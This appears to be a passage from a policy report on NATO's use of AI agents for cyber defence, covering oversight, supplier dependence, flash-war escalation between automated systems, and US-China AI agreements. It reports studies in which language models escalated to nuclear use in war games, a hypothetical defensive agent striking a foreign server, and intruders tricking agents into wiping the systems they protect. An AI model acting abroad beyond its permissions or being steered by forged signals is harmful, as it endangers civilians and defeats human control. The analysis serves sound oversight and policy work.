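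The participants built and deployed agents for cyber operations, then evaluated the results. They used Daybreak, a programme through which OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models for authorised work. The exercise was offensive, but attacking a practice network with its owner's permission is authorised work, and a defender looking for a weakness needs many of the same skills as an intruder. Because of this overlap, a supplier can't easily give an armed force defensive capability without also giving it offensive capability.

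It is unclear how well people supervised the agents. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) and *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) both mention an emphasis on human oversight, but neither lists the points at which a person had to approve an action or gives any results. This could mean that an operator confirmed every command, or that an instructor could stop the exercise.

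Exercise organisers could test whether operators are reviewing an agent's proposals by planting a few bad ones and recording how many the operators catch and how long they take. Approval counts alone would not show this. If operators accepted all 500 of an agent's proposals, the agent might have been excellent or the operators might have stopped reading.

The exercise's director for 2025 had been fairly cautious about AI. In slides for a reserve officers' event, Dall (2025) noted that a model could produce in seconds what would take people several hours to compile, but that phrasing the request took expertise, and checking the answer for errors and gaps took more. He presented AI as decision support with a human in the loop. The checking limits how much time is saved. If a three-hour task shrinks to ten seconds but an expert needs half an hour to verify the result, the work goes about six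 times faster but is still too slow for an intruder who moves on after 29 minutes.

A defensive exercise would be a better place to test automated response. NATO's main cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, was the largest in its history in 2026, with more than 1,800 participants who practised protecting energy, aviation and railways, according to a Financial Times report relayed by UNN's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026). The transformation command had told bidders that an experiment could join Cyber Coalition if it was feasible and, more importantly, if the operational staff were interested. An agent that isolates machines would have to compete for the staff's interest with planning tools, which the command favoured in its call.

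### A new centre and an old doctrine

The planned Integrated Cyber Defence Centre might eventually bring the technical and mission sides together. The allies agreed at their Washington summit in July 2024 to create it. It is to be based at NATO's military headquarters and combine civilian and military staff with industry experts. It should protect networks and warn commanders about weaknesses in cyberspace, including those in privately owned infrastructure that military operations depend on.

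It could help to seat the people who know which operation needs a server with those who can disconnect it, because network traffic does not reveal what the server is for. Together, they can write better limits in advance and decide faster when an alarm falls outside them. The centre will not give NATO authority over its members' own networks, however, so any gain in speed will be largely confined to NATO's networks.

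Money is less of an obstacle than it was. On 2 December DiMolfetta and Konkel reported that, according to an official, NATO's spending on cyber defence had risen tenfold. The alliance is investing in advanced AI models and working with companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to UNN's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз з боку росії* (2026). The tenfold figure doesn't show how much NATO spends on cyber defence in total, or how much goes to the people who check what the tools do. Dall's slides suggest that experts who can do this checking will be in demand.

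Doctrine has moved more slowly. When a bidder asked in March for NATO's policy on offensive cyber operations, the transformation command replied with a link to the 2020 edition of AJP-3.20. That edition predates the agents that operators used in Tallinn, and NATO's review of it is the natural time to settle who may authorise software to act by itself. A useful new passage would specify which types of action a commander may approve in advance, on which networks the software may take them, and when the permission expires.

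NATO doctrine needs the agreement of 32 governments, so it can't keep up with models that change every few months. It could therefore set the classes of action and let commanders decide which tools are good enough for each. People who want approval for each action would object that this leaves the important judgement to whoever runs the tests. The objection has merit, but somebody already makes the same judgement whenever a headquarters installs a product that blocks traffic automatically.

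### How Europeans use OpenAI's models

NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's technology, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts the use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, input and output combined, with each token averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Reading that much text would take more than 90,000 people working full time. The figure overstates the amount of distinct material, because a file may be counted again each time an agent returns to it, but clearly nobody at NATO is reading everything the models produce. Supervisors have to sample the work or check only its results.

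Checking AI models' results has worked well in the search for software flaws. Zorz describes a review of 27 software projects by ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, using several advanced models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, or about 84. Fox and Lion add that the review covered source code but not live applications, so, like the AI Cyber Challenge, it provides little evidence about defending a running network. The percentage also covers only the reports that maintainers assessed, so it does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

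The clearest account of what people did comes from Poland, where researchers at CERT Polska, the national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. The researchers directed the search and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes, and the team confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had seen. People made the decisions at every stage that could have affected a customer. This is slower than an automated response, but speed hardly matters for this kind of work.

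National agencies in France and Germany also have access, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported on the access and on the agents that NATO operators had built that month. So far, most published uses are at the lowest level of response: reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity and testing repairs. Losing one of these services would slow the work, but no network would immediately lose its protection. That would change if the same models began deciding which machines to isolate.

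### If a supplier withdraws the model

People other than the supervising officer can stop an agent built on a rented model. The supplier can close an account, as Anthropic did with the group that used Claude for espionage. It can also change the model in an update or train it to refuse certain requests. The American government can use export controls to restrict what American companies provide abroad. Any of these decisions could disable an allied defence, and the people making them would answer to shareholders or American voters.

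Some ability to intervene from outside may be desirable. Baldoni wants companies to suspend agents that cross thresholds set by governments, and a supplier might notice before its users do that an agent is misbehaving. But the supplier cannot see what depends on the agent. Suspending it during an intrusion might leave half the infected machines connected and half the healthy ones isolated.

A government that deploys an agent remains legally responsible for its actions even when the power to intervene passes to someone else. This applies even if the agent shuts down a neutral country's server because an update made it more aggressive, and the government did not write the update and perhaps did not know about it. NATO and its members could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model, with notice of any change and enough time to repeat their tests.

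European forces have depended on American equipment for decades, and there are good reasons not to exaggerate the danger of being cut off. The United States relies on NATO's networks too, so cutting off NATO institutions would harm American commanders. A company that abandoned an ally in a crisis would struggle to win another government contract. These protections are weaker for a national agency in Paris or Warsaw than for a NATO headquarters, because Washington could quarrel with one ally without wanting to damage the alliance. A hosted model can also stop more abruptly than most equipment. It may stop working within a minute, while an aircraft already delivered can keep flying on spare parts in stock.

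The agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, said that experience with the models would help NATO "evaluate competing solutions", which suggests that the agency does not consider its choice of supplier final. A second supplier would reduce the risk of losing access, but by less than it appears to if both are American. Suppose, using invented figures, that each company has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing its model in a given year for its own reasons. If those reasons are independent, the chance of losing both models is 0.25 per cent. A 2 per cent chance that Washington orders both companies to stop would raise that to about 2.2 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the US government, so a third American supplier would barely reduce it.

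A model that runs on NATO's or a member's own computers would be much harder to withdraw. NATO or the member would need the machines, staff to run them and a way to keep the model up to date, and might have to accept a less capable model. A cheaper precaution is to keep a small set of fixed rules ready so that ordinary software can keep blocking known hostile addresses if the model stops. Nobody abroad could switch these rules off, but they would work poorly against a new attack.

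None of the 84 questions to the transformation command concerned the loss of a model. NATO's senior cyber official, Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, did raise the subject at the alliance's annual cyber conference in November. The Brussels Times reported that he spoke of the need to withstand disruption to AI-enabled capabilities and wanted the allies to practise "continuity" realistically. A realistic exercise for a network defended by agents would switch off the model halfway through an intrusion, after it has isolated some of the servers, and leave the staff to work out which they can safely reconnect.

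## The risk of escalation between automated systems

When a defensive agent makes a mistake on NATO's own network, staff can usually work out what happened before they act. They would have far less time if the mistake had reached an adversary's network and the adversary's software was already responding. Writers on military AI call the extreme case a "flash war", in which automated systems turn an incident into a conflict before anyone intervenes.

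*AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (Wilson and Donnelly, 2026) argues that exchanges at machine speed make accidental conflict much more likely. It accepts that fully autonomous cyber warfare is not yet possible, and much of its evidence about speed comes from technology companies' websites. Nobody has observed a flash war, so the argument depends on how plausible its steps are.

### Five steps from an alarm to a conflict

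Suppose two fictional rivals, Norland and Sutland, are both holding naval exercises, and each has given its defensive software permission to act abroad.

| Time | What happens | What would break the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | A criminal gang attacks Norland's naval supply network through a server in Sutland, using code copied from Sutland's cyber unit. Norland's software blames Sutland. | Requiring evidence from outside the network before blaming a state |
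| 02:00:04 | Norland's software enters the server and shuts it down. | Letting software act only on its own network |
| 02:00:05 | The server also carried data from Sutland's coastal radars. The screens go blank, and Sutland's software classes this as the start of an attack. | In Norland, ending only the gang's program; in Sutland, checking for ordinary faults |
| 02:00:09 | Sutland's software disables the satellite link to two of Norland's ships. | Requiring a person's approval for any answer abroad |
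| 02:00:20 | Norland's software prepares to strike again. Ministers on both sides are still asleep. | Allowing one automatic action abroad, after which the software must wait |

The forged signal at the start may be easier to produce if it has to fool software rather than an analyst. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, point out that an attacker who obtains a defender's model and training data could build a copy and calculate its output for any evidence. The gang could then test false trails in private until the copy traced one to Sutland.

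Keeping software on its own network is the most dependable of these safeguards, because Norland can adopt it alone and it works even if the forgery is perfect. Norland also gives up little in this case, since a block on its own network would have stopped the gang's commands. But it doesn't restrain Sutland's software, which might still treat an ordinary radar fault as an attack and strike.

If each of the five steps had a 20 per cent chance of happening once the sequence reached it (an invented figure), about one serious incident in 3,000 would lead to the whole sequence (0.2⁵). That would be about once in 300 years with ten serious incidents a year, and about once every three years with 1,000. Lohn (2025) makes the same point without numbers in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, arguing that more attacks make it more likely that at least one will cross a threshold nobody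 meant to cross.

The chance of each step also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised each chance to 50 per cent, about one incident in 32 would escalate through every step.

### Where the comparison with the stock market fails

People who worry about flash wars often cite the American share crash of 6 May 2010, as Caton did in Tallinn. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in a heavily sold contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. Wilson and Donnelly want similar "circuit breakers" for cyber conflict.

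However, an exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same time, while Norland can pause only its own software. Its generals may fear that Sutland will use the pause to strike.

The comparison also makes a long exchange look too easy. A trading program can always sell the shares it holds, but a cyber strike needs a way into the target. In the example, Sutland could disable the satellite link within seconds only if its hackers had already broken into it, perhaps months earlier. Lohn describes cyber operations as fast to execute but slow to prepare. In many automatic exchanges, the two sides would therefore run out of targets they could reach after a step or two. Exchanges could last longer if AI shortens the preparation, or if states plant access in one another's systems in advance, as Reinhold and Reuter expect more of them to do.

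A third difference is that a trader who reacts late loses money, whereas a state may need to act within seconds to stop an attack in progress but rarely gains anything by punishing the attacker that quickly. The automated answer in the fourth step is therefore hard to justify, unless Sutland expects to lose access to the target if it waits.

### The record so far, with people deciding

States have attacked one another's computers for decades without these attacks leading to war. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, describes a study by Brandon Valeriano and colleagues that found no correlation between cyber operations and escalation to crisis or war among rival states from 2000 to 2014. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, found few aggressive attacks in data up to 2016 and concluded that attacks neither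 provoke further attacks nor deter them. The lack of a deterrent effect weakens the case for using automatic counter-attacks as a deterrent.

A later essay, quoted in Russia Matters' *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, argues that the war in Ukraine has reinforced this record. Lohn agrees that states have mostly answered cyber attacks in kind or with measures such as sanctions and arrests.

The record is less reassuring about a future with many more incidents. On the invented figures above, ten incidents a year would give about a 95 per cent chance of 16 years without a full sequence. We would therefore expect a quiet period of that length whether or not 1,000 incidents a year would be dangerous.

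An article in War on the Rocks attributes states' restraint to a mixture of deterrence and tacit bargaining: leaders fear retaliation for operations that turn deadly, and rivals learn each other's boundaries over time. The threat of retaliation deters software only if its designers make it account for the likely harm, and they may estimate that harm badly. Lohn thinks AI may be poor at predicting how people will react, especially if its training data come from the attacker's culture rather than the target's. Slow attribution has probably also encouraged restraint by giving angry officials a few weeks to calm down, a delay that an automated response would remove.

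Automation may also reduce the risk of escalation. Software is not subject to a leader's fear of looking weak before an election, and its designers can make it less likely to escalate. Lohn adds that a government might consult a model similar to its adversary's to see how the adversary would be advised to respond. This could prevent some miscalculations, but it could also tempt the government to go as far as it thinks it can without provoking escalation, and the two models might give different answers in an actual crisis.

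The closest historical evidence comes from WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that did enormous damage in many countries in 2017. Governments eventually responded with public accusations, criminal charges and sanctions. These cases are some evidence that runaway software need not start a war, but people chose every response. There is no comparable case in which both the attack and the response were automatic.

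The optimistic findings are also weakest for acute crises, the situation that matters most. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in ordinary times but are destabilising in an acute crisis. If war looks likely anyway, and cyber weapons work best as a surprise, each side has a reason to use them early. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined Chinese and American leaders' views and military practices and concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed". The National Interest's *Can Russia and the West Avoid a Major Cyber Escalation?* notes that there are almost no case studies from conventional ground wars.

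### War games with people and with language models

Researchers have used games to fill this gap. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a series of games in which military officers and university students played China and the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, reports a game in which both sides had autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. People played both sides in all of these games, so the machines' speed may explain the difference, though the scenarios also differed in many other ways.

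In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, all now very old, in three scenarios, one of which began with a cyber attack. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

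Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. At each turn, a player chose a step on a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and none ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

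Neither simulation is much evidence about software that isolates servers. The models played presidents in stories that invited drama, with no real lives at stake. Payne's 21 results also came from games with only three different players, so they are not fully independent. The effect of the deadline still deserves attention, because a defensive agent always works against one. An army could get better evidence by putting two defensive agents on a shared practice network, faking an attack between them and counting how often either one acted outside its own half of the network. No published test of trained or language-model defenders has done this.

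Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Much of the simulated players' broad approach matched that of the 214 national security experts, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their responses. This is a reason for caution about replacing an officer with a model, even if its decisions usually seem to match the officer's.

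### Deciding in advance, or keeping the pause

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, examined the problem through interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and a set of imagined futures. Workshop participants considered seven responses to an attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and placed cyber operations in a second group with conventional strikes. They apparently did not regard a cyber response as especially safe, despite the historical record.

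They thought using AI does not in itself make an attack more escalatory, and that escalation depends on the target, the damage and whether anyone dies. But speed, autonomy and opacity can make accidental escalation more likely. Kunertova expects a future in which the existing rules of engagement still work. She places flash wars in a different future, which she considers less likely but more dangerous. The study relies on expert judgement and does not assign probabilities to its futures.

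Kunertova recommends that the allies agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate authority to act, because 32 governments may otherwise be unable to decide in time. Whether this makes escalation less likely depends on which powers they delegate. Isolating NATO's own servers could not start the sequence between Norland and Sutland, but authority to strike automatically would remove the pause that is supposed to stop it.

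She would also keep how sensitive AI systems work secret from adversaries, so that they cannot judge what they would gain or lose by attacking. Caton, by contrast, wanted states to tell potential enemies about their automatic responses. Secrecy makes a system harder to fool with forged signals, but it also makes an adversary more likely to set off a response by accident. NATO could perhaps reduce both risks by announcing that its software never acts abroad by itself while keeping its detection methods secret.

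The announcement would work only if an adversary believed it. Lohn also warns that intruders may trick defensive agents into disconnecting or wiping the systems they protect, and officers who see a headquarters go offline may assume the enemy has attacked.

### Why limits are hard to verify

A treaty could forbid software from acting on foreign computers without a person's approval, but Reinhold and Reuter explain why inspectors could not count autonomous cyber weapons as they count missiles. Anyone can copy the code perfectly, it has no fixed location, and little in it distinguishes a military system from a civilian one. A single line in a settings file could determine whether an agent may act abroad, and the agent's owner could change that line after the inspectors left.

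They suggest that AI itself could help with verification. Two states might agree on a program that examines a piece of software and reports only whether it is a weapon. To show that nobody had tampered with the program, the states would calculate its hash, a long number derived from its contents. Changing even one character of the program would produce a different number.

The hash would show that the checking program was unchanged, but not that the software a state submitted for checking was the software running on its military network. The two states would also have to agree on what counts as a weapon. Reinhold and Reuter present the idea as an outline that would need further work.

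Investigators might learn more from a captured agent. Lohn suggests testing it to find out when it would choose to do damage. The results would be more useful for explaining a past attack than for predicting the next one, because its owner can update the other copies.

Some people would prefer no binding limits. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (May 2026) supports talks and crisis channels but warns that enforceable limits on American AI would let other countries catch up. That objection is reasonable when only one side would obey the limit. It has less force against a rule that software may not strike abroad by itself, because a state that follows this rule alone still reduces its own chance of starting a war by mistake. The state gives up some speed but can keep developing the technology.

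### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI safety in May 2026, but by September few details were public and trust was low, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two presidents' September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

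Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. The American text, unlike the Chinese one, calls AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred term. Neither government mentions cyber operations in the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

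Some earlier proposals were more specific. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from July 2026, proposed a channel that would have covered a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. It argued that the existing hotlines lacked adequate speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommended regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on a military agreement on safety at sea.

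Even a good channel could not interrupt an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, but it could stop ministers from making things worse at 02:10. Norland would have to know what its software had done, and Sutland would have to believe the explanation. Reinhold and Reuter warn that a state may be unable to explain actions its AI took automatically. Kunertova advises NATO not to shift its red lines when an adversary claims an accident or a loss of control. This is sensible if the adversary is lying, but in the example Norland would be telling the truth. A detailed log would help if Norland were willing to share it, though it might reveal how Norland's defences work.

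In November the presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). News reports of the agreement rest on his account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

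Bessent's wording was narrower than the headlines. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Blocking traffic or isolating a server at home is not a major military action, so the agreement as he described it would not restrict most automated defence. It might not cover shutting down a single foreign server either. In the example, neither government's software does anything that looks major until the ships lose their satellite link, and by then only one safeguard is left. The word "involved" could also include pre-authorisation.

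The September channel is therefore more likely to be useful in cyber defence than the November understanding, provided that the two governments decide that it covers cyber incidents. They would also need to settle who answers it at night and whether that person can find out what the software has just done.
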